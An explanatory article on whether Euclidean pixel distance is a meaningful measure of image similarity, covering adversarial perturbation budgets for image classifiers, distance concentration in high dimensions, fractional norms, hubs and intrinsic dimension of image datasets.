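# Is Euclidean Distance a Meaningful Measure of Closeness for Images?

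## What does Euclidean distance between two images measure?

The Euclidean distance between two images is the straight-line distance between two points whose coordinates are the images' pixel values. It is one of the simplest measures of how much two images differ. Engineers have long used a version of it to evaluate image compression and noise removal. More recently, researchers studying the security of image classifiers (programs that give an image a label such as "cat" or "truck") have used it to define which changes to an image are too small to matter.

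There are two common objections to using Euclidean distance to compare images. The first is that with thousands of coordinates, distances between independently drawn points tend to become nearly equal. The second is that pixel distances do not follow human judgements of similarity. How serious either objection is depends on what the distance is used for, so it helps to define the distance first.

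### From a picture to a point

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values. Reading the grid row by row gives a list of n numbers, which is a point in n-dimensional space. A colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue, so each pixel contributes three numbers. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers mostly divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) do in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. On that scale, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit file can hold is 1/255, or one grey level.

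Most of the numbers in this field come from three datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28×28 pixels, or 784 values. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph is 32×32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, commonly resized for classifiers to 224×224 pixels, or 150,528 values.

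Since every value lies between 0 and 1, every possible image lies inside an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* that the longest distance in this cube, between opposite corners, is √n. This is the distance between an all-black and an all-white image, and it equals 28 for MNIST, 55.4 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a 224×224 colour image. The centre of the cube is a flat mid-grey image, and every image of the same size lies within √n/2 of it.

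### The norms

Subtract one image from another, value by value, and the result is a list of n differences. A norm turns that list into a single size. Three are in common use:

- L2, the Euclidean distance: square every difference, add up the squares, take the square root.
- L∞: the largest single difference, whatever the others are.
- L0: the number of pixels that differ at all, by however little. (Some authors count values instead, so that one colour pixel can count three times.)

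Engineers more often quote the mean squared error (MSE), which is the sum of the squared differences divided by n. It carries the same information as L2, because L2 = √(n × MSE). The square root of the MSE is the root-mean-square (RMS) change per value, which is what "average change" means below. It equals L2/√n, which is also the distance as a fraction of the cube's diagonal. The RMS change equals the ordinary mean size of the changes when every value changes by the same amount, and exceeds it when the amounts differ.

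MSE figures usually refer to the 0–255 scale, which is easy to overlook. An MSE of 100 on that scale is an RMS change of 10 grey levels. Between two CIFAR-10 images with pixel values rescaled to 0–1, that is an L2 distance of 10/255 × 55.4, or about 2.2.

Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, explain why the measure has lasted. It has no parameters to set and takes only one multiplication and two additions per value. It is also smooth and convex, so it suits any method that searches for a best image by following gradients, and people keep reporting it because others do. Wang and Bovik also list the properties an engineer accepts by using it or any other Lp norm. Shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way doesn't change the distance. A given pattern of differences has the same size whichever image it is added to. It doesn't matter whether a value went up or down, and a value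 in a patch of sky counts as much as one in a face.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The present interest in very small distances goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). They took images that a neural network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change, in L2, that would make the network give a chosen wrong label, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. Because this is hard to solve exactly, they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the chosen label, and searched for the weighting that gave the smallest successful change.

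"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports small changes to images that caused misclassification in every network tested, and calls the changed images adversarial examples. On MNIST, an RMS change of about 0.06, which is an L2 distance of about 1.7 over 784 pixel values, reduced the accuracy of two networks to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly. For AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet, the average RMS change was 0.0065, or less than two grey levels.

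Szegedy and colleagues minimised the L2 distance but did not derive a threshold for how small it had to be, as *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* notes in a 2015 comparison of the early definitions. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) had a principled candidate for a threshold in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and it led them to L∞. They argued that if a camera or file format discards everything below 1/255, a classifier should not respond differently when every value changes by less than that.

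They also showed why such a change can still do harm. A linear classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average size m and each of the n values moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε × m × n. When ε is one grey level, the rise is about 12m on a CIFAR-10 image and 590m on a 224×224 one, though the L∞ distance is 1/255 in both cases. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are all equally large, the aligned change moves the score √n times as far as random signs typically would, at the same L2 distance.

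Carlini and Wagner then built separate attacks for L0, L2 and L∞, and all three succeeded every time against a defence that had looked strong. On one ImageNet network, changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value was enough. They used these three norms because earlier work had, and wrote that no distance metric "is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity".

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out the formulation of adversarial robustness that is still used, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They fixed the set of changes an attacker may make to an image, then trained the network on the worst change they could find in that set for each training image. Their sets were L∞ balls, with a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% under the strongest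 attack they ran on it directly.

The radius is the perturbation budget, ε. The norm-bounded threat model assumes that an attacker can make any change within the budget and none beyond it. In this setting, an adversarial example is a misclassified image within ε of a correctly classified original. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that stay correctly classified under the strongest known attacks within the budget. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend stating such a threat model because a claim of robustness without one cannot be falsified. They also state plainly that the model assumes a small change under the chosen measure does not alter the true class.

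More depends on that presupposition now than in 2014. The argument from camera precision covers a change of one grey level, but a budget of 8/255 allows eight. (Goodfellow and colleagues had gone up to 0.25 on MNIST, reasoning that its pixels are essentially either ink or no ink.) *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which presents a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, justifies today's budgets by saying that they come from earlier literature, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same. Habit also seems to explain much of the use of pixel norms. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found 27 that used pixel norms in attacks, half of them because other papers had.

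Recent papers still measure perturbation budgets in Lp norms. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call an L∞ budget of 8/255 the most common CIFAR setting, and judge networks to be far less robust than human vision. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends plotting robust accuracy over a range of budgets instead of reporting it at one, but measures the budgets in the same norms.

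### Converting between budgets

Perturbation budgets in different norms are hard to compare until they are in the same units. For a change to an image with n values, the L2 norm is at least the L∞ norm and at most √n times the L∞ norm. It reaches that maximum when every value changes by the full L∞ amount.

| Images | Budget | Largest L2 distance allowed | RMS change at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
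| MNIST (√n = 28) | L∞ 0.3 | 8.4 | 76.5/255 |
| CIFAR-10 (√n = 55.4) | L2 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 1.74 | 8/255 |
| 224×224 colour (√n = 388) | L∞ 4/255 | 6.1 | 4/255 |
| 224×224 colour | L2 3 | 3 | 2.0/255 |
| 224×224 colour | L2 30 | 30 | 19.7/255 |

The two CIFAR-10 budgets and the L∞ budget for ImageNet are RobustBench's standards. The L2 budgets of 3 and 30 come from *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), which trained a network with a budget of 3 and used it to alter images with a budget of 30.

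Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image to 224×224 by turning each pixel into a 7×7 block leaves the picture the same but gives it 49 times as many values, so every L2 distance between images enlarged this way grows sevenfold. An L2 budget of 0.5 on the original images is therefore equivalent to 3.5 on the enlarged ones. A budget of 3 at 224×224 is slightly stricter per value than 0.5 on CIFAR-10, even though the number is six times as large.

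Neither of the two CIFAR-10 budgets contains the other. Under L∞ 8/255, an attacker can shift all 3,072 values by eight grey levels, which moves the image more than three times as far in L2 distance as the L2 budget allows. Under L2 0.5, an attacker can change a single value by half its range, which exceeds the L∞ budget. L2 distance alone does not distinguish a concentrated change from a diffuse one. Turning one black pixel white in a CIFAR-10 image moves it a distance of √3, or 1.73, almost the same as shifting every value by 8/255.

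Robustness is also impossible beyond a certain distance. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, so no classifier can succeed. The corresponding L2 distance for CIFAR-10 is 27.7, half the diagonal of the image space. Most photographs are closer to grey than that because they aren't made up only of pure black and pure white.

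### Three questions

Whether Euclidean distance is "meaningful" for images is really three questions, and people who argue about it are often answering different ones.

1. Do L2 distances differ enough from one another to rank images as nearer and farther?
2. If they do, does the ranking match what the images show?
3. Does a very small L2 distance leave an image's content unchanged?

Two images can look alike and still be far apart in Euclidean distance. For example, imagine a 32×32 colour image, with values from 0 to 1, made of alternating black and white vertical stripes one pixel wide and enlarged on a screen until the stripes are easy to see. Changing every value by 2.3/255 produces an image at a distance of 0.5 from the original. A blank mid-grey image is at a distance of 27.7. Moving the stripes one pixel to the right swaps black and white throughout, which produces an image at a distance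 of 55.4, the largest possible for images of this size.

These distances differ enough to rank, but the ranking doesn't match visual similarity. A blank image is closer to the striped image than a copy of the stripes shifted by one pixel is. A change of 0.5 in Euclidean distance is harmless here however an attacker distributes it, since at worst it moves one of the 3,072 values halfway along its range.

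The last of those depends on the task. Suppose the images are 28×28 black squares, except that one particular pixel has a brightness of 0.4 in some of them, and the label records whether it does. The two classes are then 0.4 apart, so an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can turn an image from one class into a genuine example of the other.

Real photographs behave like the stripes often enough that students are routinely warned about it. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), shows a portrait next to three altered copies, one partly covered, one shifted by a pixel and one tinted, all at the same pixel distance from the original. The lecture advises never using pixel distance in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the closest training image. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing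 Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports on two CIFAR-sized photographs that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. Each altered photograph was at an L2 distance of at least 15.83 from its original, more than thirty times the usual limit for adversarial examples, but the animals were still plainly a dog and a horse.

A nearest-neighbour classifier works only if the answer to the first two questions is yes, whereas the norm-bounded threat model needs only the third to hold, at the budget in use. Szegedy and colleagues made this distinction in 2013. They accepted that views of one object from different angles can be far apart in pixel space and still share a label, and they relied on the narrower claim that imperceptibly small changes do not normally alter what an image shows.

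## When do distances between points in high-dimensional space become nearly equal?

The worry that distances in high dimensions don't separate near points from far ones comes from database research. By the 1990s, image search systems were describing each picture by a long list of numbers, treating the list as a point in high-dimensional space, and answering a query with the nearest stored point. In *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) asked when that answer is meaningful. They called a query unstable if most stored points are almost as close to it as the nearest one, meaning less than (1 + ε) times as far away for some small ε.

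Relative contrast is a common measure of how much the distances from a point differ. It is the gap between the farthest and nearest distances, divided by the nearest distance. If the nearest point is 10 away and the farthest is 12 away, the relative contrast is 0.2. The loss of this contrast as the dimension grows is usually called distance concentration.

Concentration of measure, which underlies the theorems on whether adversarial examples are unavoidable, means that nearly all of a distribution lies within a short distance of any set that contains half of it. It is different from distance concentration, which affects whether a ranking of neighbours is informative.

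### The theorem and its converse

Draw a fixed number of stored points independently from one distribution, and draw a query point independently of them. Let D be the distance from the query to a stored point. Beyer and colleagues proved that if

Var(D) / E(D)² → 0 as the dimension n grows,

then for every ε > 0, the probability that the farthest stored point is at most (1 + ε) times as far away as the nearest tends to 1. The condition may use any fixed power of D instead of D itself. For Euclidean distance the square is convenient, since it removes the square root.

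The proof starts by dividing each distance by the mean distance. Each ratio has mean 1, and the condition makes its variance shrink to zero as the dimension grows, so it is almost certain to lie close to 1 when the dimension is high. Because the number of stored points is fixed, the same holds for all the ratios at once, including the largest and the smallest. Dividing the largest ratio by the smallest cancels the mean and leaves the farthest distance over the nearest, which must also approach 1.

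Distances can become nearly equal even when the coordinates are not independent. Beyer and colleagues give an example in which every coordinate is correlated with every other and each new coordinate has a larger variance than the last.

The theorem also doesn't give a rate of convergence, and convergence can be very slow. In another of their examples, the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, but the i-th has variance 1/i, so later coordinates matter less. The theorem's condition holds, but the standard deviation of the distance is still about 10% of its mean at n = 3,072 and about 7% at n = 150,528. So even when distances provably concentrate in the limit, they may not have concentrated at the size of an actual image.

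Durrant and Kabán (2009), in *When Is 'Nearest Neighbour' Meaningful*, gave the converse, that if the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest tends to 1, then the relative variance, Var(D)/E(D)², tends to zero. They too allow any fixed power of D. They assume a sample large enough for the mean to lie between its smallest and largest distances. As the ratio of those two tends to 1, so does each distance divided by the mean, because the mean and all the other distances lie between them. To conclude that the relative variance tends to zero, one must also assume that rare, enormous distances don't keep it up. Pixel values between 0 and 1 rule those out as long as the mean squared distance grows in proportion to n.

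The converse is useful in practice because it means that if the relative variance doesn't vanish as dimensions are added, the contrast doesn't either. Relative variance is also much easier to estimate from a sample than the smallest and largest distances.

### Random points in a cube

The standard example is a set of points drawn uniformly from the unit cube, with every coordinate independent. If each coordinate is a pixel value, these points are images of random static.

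Each coordinate has variance 1/12. Pepin (2026) notes in *Local Cluster Cardinality Estimation for Adaptive Mean Shift* that the mean squared distance between two independent draws from one distribution is twice the sum of the coordinate variances, which here is n/6. Lopez Fune (2026) gives a general approximation for the spread in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*. If the squared difference at one coordinate has mean μ and variance σ², then for large n the distance has a mean of about √(nμ) and a variance of about σ²/(4μ). In the cube, μ is 1/6 and σ² is 7/180, so the distance has a variance of about 7/120 and a standard deviation of about 0.24 for any large n.

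| Size of image | n | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Share of mean | Relative contrast, 50,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 11.4 | 0.24 | 2.1% | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 22.6 | 0.24 | 1.1% | 0.09 |
| 224×224 colour | 150,528 | 158 | 0.24 | 0.15% | 0.01 |

The last column assumes that distances from a typical query are normally distributed, which is approximately true at these sizes. Relative differences in distance are much larger in low dimensions. Beyer and colleagues simulated a million uniform points and found that in one dimension the farthest was about ten million times as far from the query as the nearest. In ten dimensions the ratio was six orders of magnitude smaller, and in twenty it was about 4.

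As the dimension of random static grows, the relative contrast between distances vanishes, but their absolute spread stays about the same. An approximate search that may return anything within 10% of the nearest distance is useless on 50,000 CIFAR-sized images of static, because all of them qualify. An exact search is more robust to noise than the relative contrast suggests. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of one grey level (1/255) to every value of the query image changes its distance to any particular stored image by only about 0.004, because most of the noise is perpendicular to the line between the two images. The gap between the nearest and second-nearest distances averages about 0.05, so the nearest neighbour will usually stay the same.

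The ranking is still uninformative, because in random static a nearest neighbour has nothing in common with the query. But the distances are nearly equal only relative to their size, so an objection that relies on the differences between them being too small to measure would be wrong even for this example.

### Correlation and the exceptions

Distances between random points in the cube concentrate because the coordinates are independent. The squared distance is a sum of n terms, one per coordinate. Its variance and the square of its mean both expand into n² terms, and those of the variance are covariances, one for each pair of coordinates. When the coordinates are independent, only the n covariances that pair a coordinate with itself are nonzero, so the variance grows like n and the relative variance falls like 1/n. If each coordinate is correlated only with a few neighbours, the variance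 still grows like n, and distances still concentrate. Durrant and Kabán attribute all of Beyer and colleagues' examples of concentration to this kind of sparse correlation. Distances can stay unequal as n grows without bound only if a substantial share of all pairs of coordinates vary together.

Durrant and Kabán also looked at data in which a few hidden factors influence many coordinates, with independent noise added. A crude version for images has a single factor, overall brightness, shared by every pixel. If brightness and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the relative variance of the squared distance approaches 0.5 as the number of pixels grows. For the uniform cube, it is 1.4/n, or less than 0.0005 at n = 3,072.

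Irrelevant coordinates can make distances concentrate again. If only one pixel in ten carries the brightness factor and the rest are noise, the limit of the relative variance drops from 0.5 to about 0.017. If the share of informative pixels tends to zero, so does the relative variance. Durrant and Kabán's condition for avoiding concentration requires the contribution of the hidden factors to grow at least as fast as that of the noise.

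Having many factors doesn't necessarily make distances nearly equal. In one of their simulations, the number of independent factors rose to 1,000 along with the number of coordinates, and the contrast between distances persisted. The weights connecting factors to coordinates were random numbers between 0 and 3. Because all the weights were positive, the coordinates tended to rise and fall together, and a single direction carried about three quarters of the variance the factors produced. When they made the weight vectors orthogonal, so that no direction dominated, distances became more nearly equal as they added factors.

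Distances can be nearly equal in one real dataset and well separated in another with a similar number of dimensions. Durrant and Kabán compared gene-expression measurements with collections of text. In a set of tumour samples with 9,857 values each, half of the other samples were always within 1.29 times the distance to the nearest one (1.67 times the squared distance). The set had only 25 samples, and other researchers had found that standard classifiers failed on it. Distances were much better separated in a collection of 1,740 conference papers, even though it had more dimensions, with 13,649 word counts per paper.

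Beyer and colleagues described three kinds of cases in which nearest neighbours can still be meaningful in high dimensions.

- **The query is close to a stored point.** If a stored point matches the query exactly, the nearest distance is zero and the answer is clear, barring duplicates. A near match works too. But keeping the match within a fixed distance gets harder as dimensions are added, since each adds another term to the sum.
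- **The data form clusters, and the query falls inside one.** The points of that cluster are then clearly closer than everything else. Within the cluster, distances may concentrate as before, so the sensible answer is the whole cluster and not its single nearest member. If the query may fall outside every cluster, the theorem applies to the choice of cluster instead.
- **The data have a low underlying dimension.** Points on a line remain a one-dimensional problem however many coordinates describe them. Beyer and colleagues also simulated points on a two-dimensional plane inside spaces of up to 100 dimensions, and the contrast stayed about as high as for uniform points in one or two dimensions.

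Image classification plausibly involves all three to some degree. Photographs of the same kind of thing may cluster, a test image may have a near-duplicate in the training set, and images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels.

Beyer and colleagues tested a collection of about 13,500 images, using colour histograms rather than pixel values. The histograms, which record how much of each colour a picture contains, were reduced to 64 dimensions. For 85% of queries, the nearest neighbour was distinct enough that fewer than half of the images lay within three times its distance from the query. Beyer and colleagues said only that such neighbours were "perhaps" meaningful, partly because a colour histogram is itself a rough measure of similarity.

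### Does another norm help?

If squaring the differences causes the problem, a different exponent might avoid it. The Lp norm raises the absolute differences to the power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root. In *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?*, Hinneburg, Aggarwal and Keim (2000) found that the absolute gap between the farthest and nearest distances scales as n^(1/p − 1/2), where n is the number of dimensions. For L1, the sum of absolute differences, the gap grows like √n. For L2 it tends to a constant, as in the cube. For L3 and above it shrinks to zero, and they concluded that nearest-neighbour search in those norms is meaningless in high dimensions.

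That conclusion goes too far. Distances grow like n^(1/p), so the gap relative to the distance shrinks like 1/√n for every p. The shrinking gap in L3 also doesn't mean that noise swamps it, because the effect of small independent pixel noise on an Lp distance shrinks at the same rate as the gap. The exponent 1/p − 1/2 mostly reflects each norm's units.

In *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001) extended the idea by proposing distances with p below 1, usually called fractional norms. They are not true norms, because a detour can be shorter than the direct route. With p = 0.5, the direct distance from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is 4, but the distance through (1, 0) is 1 + 1 = 2. Search methods that depend on the triangle inequality therefore can't use them.

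Fractional norms increase contrast, but only by a modest constant factor. *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate* (Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas from which the gain for the uniform cube can be calculated. At n = 3,072 dimensions, the standard deviation of the distance is 1.1% of its mean for L2, 1.3% for L1 and 1.5% for p = 0.5, and it approaches 2.0% as p approaches zero. In any dimension, this ratio for p between 0 and 2 is less than twice that for L2. Tyukin and colleagues also proved that, for a broad class of distributions with independent coordinates, the probability that a norm differs from its typical size by a given percentage falls exponentially with n, with a minimum rate that holds for all p.

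They found one exception. If coordinates are exactly zero with some positive probability, a small enough p prevents concentration, because the measure then depends mainly on how many coordinates are non-zero. MNIST resembles this case because two digits differ by exactly zero at many background pixels. But in a simulation where coordinates were either 0 or 1, replacing the zeros with 0.001, a quarter of a grey level, was enough to restore concentration. A very small p also creates near-ties when there are many more points than coordinates, because large groups of points must then have the same number of non-zero coordinates.

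François, Wertz and Verleysen, in *The concentration of fractional distances* (2007), compared norms by the standard deviation of the distance divided by its mean. Unlike relative contrast, this ratio is not determined by the two most extreme points in the sample. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) similarly argues that the theorem of Beyer and colleagues uses a worst-case comparison, between the nearest point and the farthest, and that comparing the nearest point with the average point shows how hard a typical search is. Neither ratio takes labels into account, so neither shows whether more contrast would help a nearest-neighbour classifier, which depends on close points sharing a label.

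In *Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help to overcome the curse of dimensionality*, Mirkes, Allohibi and Gorban (2020) tested whether lowering p in the Lp distance helps keep distances distinct. They generated 10,000 uniform points in up to 200 dimensions and measured contrast for eight values of p, from 0.01 to infinity. Smaller p always gave more contrast, but contrast fell in the same way for all eight values, and the differences between them shrank as dimensions were added. They then ran an 11-nearest-neighbour classifier on 37 two-class problems from 25 public datasets, preparing the data in three ways and scoring the results in three ways. In all nine combinations, the test that compared all eight values together found no significant difference between p = 0.5, p = 1 and p = 2.

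Pairwise tests, uncorrected for the number of comparisons, mostly placed L2 slightly behind L1, so L1 may have a small advantage. But higher contrast evidently doesn't produce better neighbours. The measure with the most contrast, p = 0.01, did badly, and on unprocessed data it found the fewest neighbours of the right class on 19 of the 37 problems.

### Hubs

Concentration can also distort a ranking, even when the distances are easy to tell apart, by making some points near neighbours of very many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2009), in *Nearest Neighbors in High-Dimensional Data*, called these points hubs. They drew 10,000 points uniformly from a cube and counted how often each appeared on another point's list of five nearest neighbours. The average count has to be five, since every list has five entries. In three dimensions the counts stayed fairly close to five, but in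 100 dimensions a few points appeared on more than 100 lists and correspondingly many appeared on very few. *Choosing ℓp norms in high-dimensional spaces based on hub analysis* uses the term anti-hubs for points that hubs push out of every list.

Hubs are the points closest to the centre of the data. In three dimensions, Radovanović and colleagues found almost no correlation between a point's distance from the mean and the number of lists it appeared on. In 100 dimensions, the correlation was −0.87. The cube calculation shows why. At n = 3,072, a typical point is 16 from the centre, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. A point three standard deviations closer to the centre than usual is also about 0.27 closer to the average other point. That advantage is larger than the standard deviation of the distances between points, 0.24, whereas in a low-dimensional space it would be trivial.

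An image close to the average image is therefore more likely to be among another image's nearest neighbours, regardless of what it shows. Changing the norm doesn't remove the effect. Radovanović and colleagues also saw hubs with L0.5 and with cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two points.

They then examined 50 real datasets. Hubs were more closely associated with an estimate of the data's underlying dimension (a correlation of 0.80) than with the number of coordinates (0.62). They also shuffled the values within each coordinate, which preserves each coordinate's distribution but removes the correlations between them. In most datasets this made hubs considerably more pronounced, so the correlations that preserve contrast also seem to limit hubs. Real hubs tended to sit near the centre of their own cluster rather than that of the whole dataset.

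A hub does little harm if it shares a label with the points that list it as a neighbour. Radovanović and colleagues found that the share of neighbours with a different label depended on how much the clusters mixed classes, and hardly at all on dimension. In high dimensions, though, a few points accounted for more of these mismatches. Giving those points less weight in the vote made nearest-neighbour classifiers more accurate on several datasets. A set of 5,620 handwritten digits, with 64 values each, contained hubs, but only 4.4% of the digits' ten nearest neighbours had a different label.

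## Do distances between real images become nearly equal?

Beyer and colleagues' theorem applies only if the relative variance of distances shrinks to zero as the dimension grows. *Intrinsic Dimension of Geometric Data Sets*, a 2018 paper on measuring dimension from distances, says real data rarely meet the theorem's assumptions. Photographs are worth checking because their pixels vary together. A blue pixel in a patch of sky usually has blue neighbours, and a dark exposure lowers every pixel value in the picture.

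Distances between images remain clearly different from one another only if a substantial share of all pixel pairs, not just adjacent ones, vary together. Photographs meet this condition because a patch of sky that fills a tenth of the picture contains a tenth of the pixels at any resolution.

### How many directions carry the variance

Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions in image space along which a set of images varies without correlation. Each direction has a variance, λ. For photographs, the directions with the largest variances are broad patterns, such as overall brightness or a light top half above a dark bottom half. The participation ratio turns the list of variances into an effective number of directions:

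PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

It equals n if all n variances are the same, and 1 if a single direction has all the variance. If two directions have 90% and 10% of the variance, it equals 1.2, so a direction with little variance adds little to it.

The participation ratio determines how much distances vary if the images follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution, in which uncorrelated directions are also independent. Draw two images and subtract one from the other. Along a direction with variance λ, the difference is normal with mean zero and variance 2λ, so its square has mean 2λ and variance 8λ². Rotating the axes doesn't change Euclidean distances, so the squared distance D² is the sum of these squares over all directions. Its mean is 2Σλ and its variance is 8Σλ². Therefore

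Var(D²) / E(D²)² = 8Σλ² / (2Σλ)² = 2 / PR.

A small percentage change in a distance changes its square by about twice that percentage, so the standard deviation of the distance is about √(1/(2 PR)) times its mean.

Salvatore and colleagues measured the participation ratio of photographs as a baseline for comparison with the far larger region of image space that a network assigns to a class. The ratio was about 10 within a CIFAR-10 class (10 for cats and 11 for trucks) and about 20 for 224×224 photographs from LSUN, a collection of scenes such as bedrooms.

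| Images | Participation ratio | Standard deviation of distance, as share of mean |
|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-10 class | about 10 | 22% |
| LSUN scenes, 224×224 | about 20 | 16% |
| Independent Gaussian values, CIFAR-10 size | 3,072 | 1.3% |
| Independent Gaussian values, 224×224 colour | 150,528 | 0.18% |

The percentages for photographs are approximations. Converting from squared distance to distance adds little error; with ten equal variances, the exact figure is 22.6%. The Gaussian assumption matters more, because the variance of D² depends on the shape of the distribution, although its mean is 2Σλ for any distribution. For example, independent uniform values give a relative variance of 1.4/n instead of the Gaussian 2/n. For photographs, the variance may well be larger than the Gaussian one, since some have almost no contrast and others have a lot, which spreads distances out further.

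The 22% also includes differences between queries, because an unusual image is far from everything. In the Gaussian case, these differences account for a quarter of the variance of D². A nearest-neighbour search compares distances from a single query, and those would vary by about 19%.

### Measured distances

Researchers in similarity search use this relationship in reverse to estimate dimension from a histogram of distances. They divide the squared mean distance by twice the variance, so a histogram that is narrower relative to its mean gives a higher estimate. *Curse of Dimensionality in the Application of Pivot-based Indexes* (2009) discusses this measure, which is named after Edgar Chávez. For Gaussian data, it approximately equals the participation ratio.

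Published histograms of pixel distances cover simple images best. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) plots distances between MNIST digits after reducing them from 784 values to the 30 directions with the most variance. The histogram is bell-shaped. Distances from a digit to its two nearest neighbours and to a randomly chosen digit fall mostly in two well-separated ranges, with only 0.3% of the distances in the overlap. This separation is weaker evidence against nearly equal distances than it appears, because even in random static the nearest of many thousands of images is measurably closer than a random one, though only by a few percent. Dropping the low-variance directions also somewhat raises the contrast between near and far distances, because those directions add nearly the same amount to every distance.

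*Expressive Score-Based Priors for Distribution Matching with Geometry-Preserving Regularization* (2025) compares distances between images that share a label with distances between images that don't. On MNIST and USPS, two sets of handwritten digits, pixel distance separates the two kinds of pair fairly well. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces labelled here by hair colour, it separates them poorly. Distances between features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, separate them much better.

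The CelebA result does not by itself show distance concentration. Two histograms can coincide even when both are wide. Some pairs of faces may be twice as far apart as others for reasons unrelated to hair colour, such as the background. The distances would then still rank the images, but by those other differences rather than by hair colour.

*On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* tested more directly whether contrast depends on the number of coordinates. It measured the average distance divided by the nearest distance for four kinds of image descriptor, which are lists of numbers computed from an image, not raw pixels. Each collection had 95,000 entries. The paper counted the directions needed to hold 85% of the variance and predicted the contrast from that count, which is a different measure of effective dimension from the participation ratio.

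| Descriptor | Values | Directions with 85% of variance | Average ÷ nearest, measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT (local gradients) | 128 | 40 | 4.23 | 3.94 |
| GIST (overall layout) | 384 | 71 | 1.78 | 1.87 |
| Colour histogram | 1,382 | 22 | 4.81 | 8.10 |
| Counts of local features | 10,000 | 71 | 1.66 | 1.87 |

GIST and the feature counts both need 71 directions and have almost the same contrast, although one has 26 times as many values as the other. The theory is a rough guide to contrast, since its prediction for colour histograms is far off. The number of values is a much worse guide, because the 1,382-value histograms have the highest contrast of the four.

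Pixel distance also works for finding copies in CIFAR-10. *Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how Nicholas Carlini and others generated about a million images with 16 models trained on the dataset and compared each one with every training image. They identified 1,280 memorised images by looking for generated images that were much closer to one training image than to other nearby training images.

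An exact copy would stand out even among images of static, so this method's mistakes are more informative. *SolidMark* (2025) ranked 5,000 generated images with the same measure and found that the top matches were mostly pictures of nearly a single colour. Two such pictures differ little at most pixels even if neither is a copy of the other. Comparing the images patch by patch and keeping only the largest difference reduces the problem. The false matches are consistently plain images, whereas they would be arbitrary if high dimension were the cause.

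### Intrinsic dimension

The participation ratio describes typical pairs of images. For near neighbours, the intrinsic dimension, the number of variables needed to describe the images locally, is more relevant. If images fill a d-dimensional surface evenly, the number of images within a distance r of a given one grows like r^d. Increasing r by 10% then takes in about four times as many images at d = 14, and about 10^127 times as many at d = 3,072. In practice, all the neighbours at d = 3,072 are at nearly the same distance.

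Estimators of intrinsic dimension work backwards from this. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used the distances T₁, T₂, … from an image to its nearest neighbour, its second nearest and so on, up to the k-th. Their estimate is

d = 1 / (average of log(T_k / T_j)),

where the average runs over all images and over the k − 1 neighbours closer than the k-th. If those neighbours are almost as far away as the k-th, the logarithms are small and the estimate is high.

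With k between 3 and 20, the estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. Since the formula uses only measured distances, the estimates also describe contrast. An estimate of 26 at k = 20 means that the twentieth-nearest CIFAR-10 image is on average about 4% farther away than the nineteen before it. For 50,000 images of static of the same size, the difference is about 0.3%.

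The method assumes that images are spread evenly within each small neighbourhood, which nobody can check directly for photographs. Pope and colleagues tested the method on artificial images of basenjis, a dog breed, made by a generator with all but ten of its inputs fixed at zero. This meant the true dimension could be at most 10, and the estimates were around 10.

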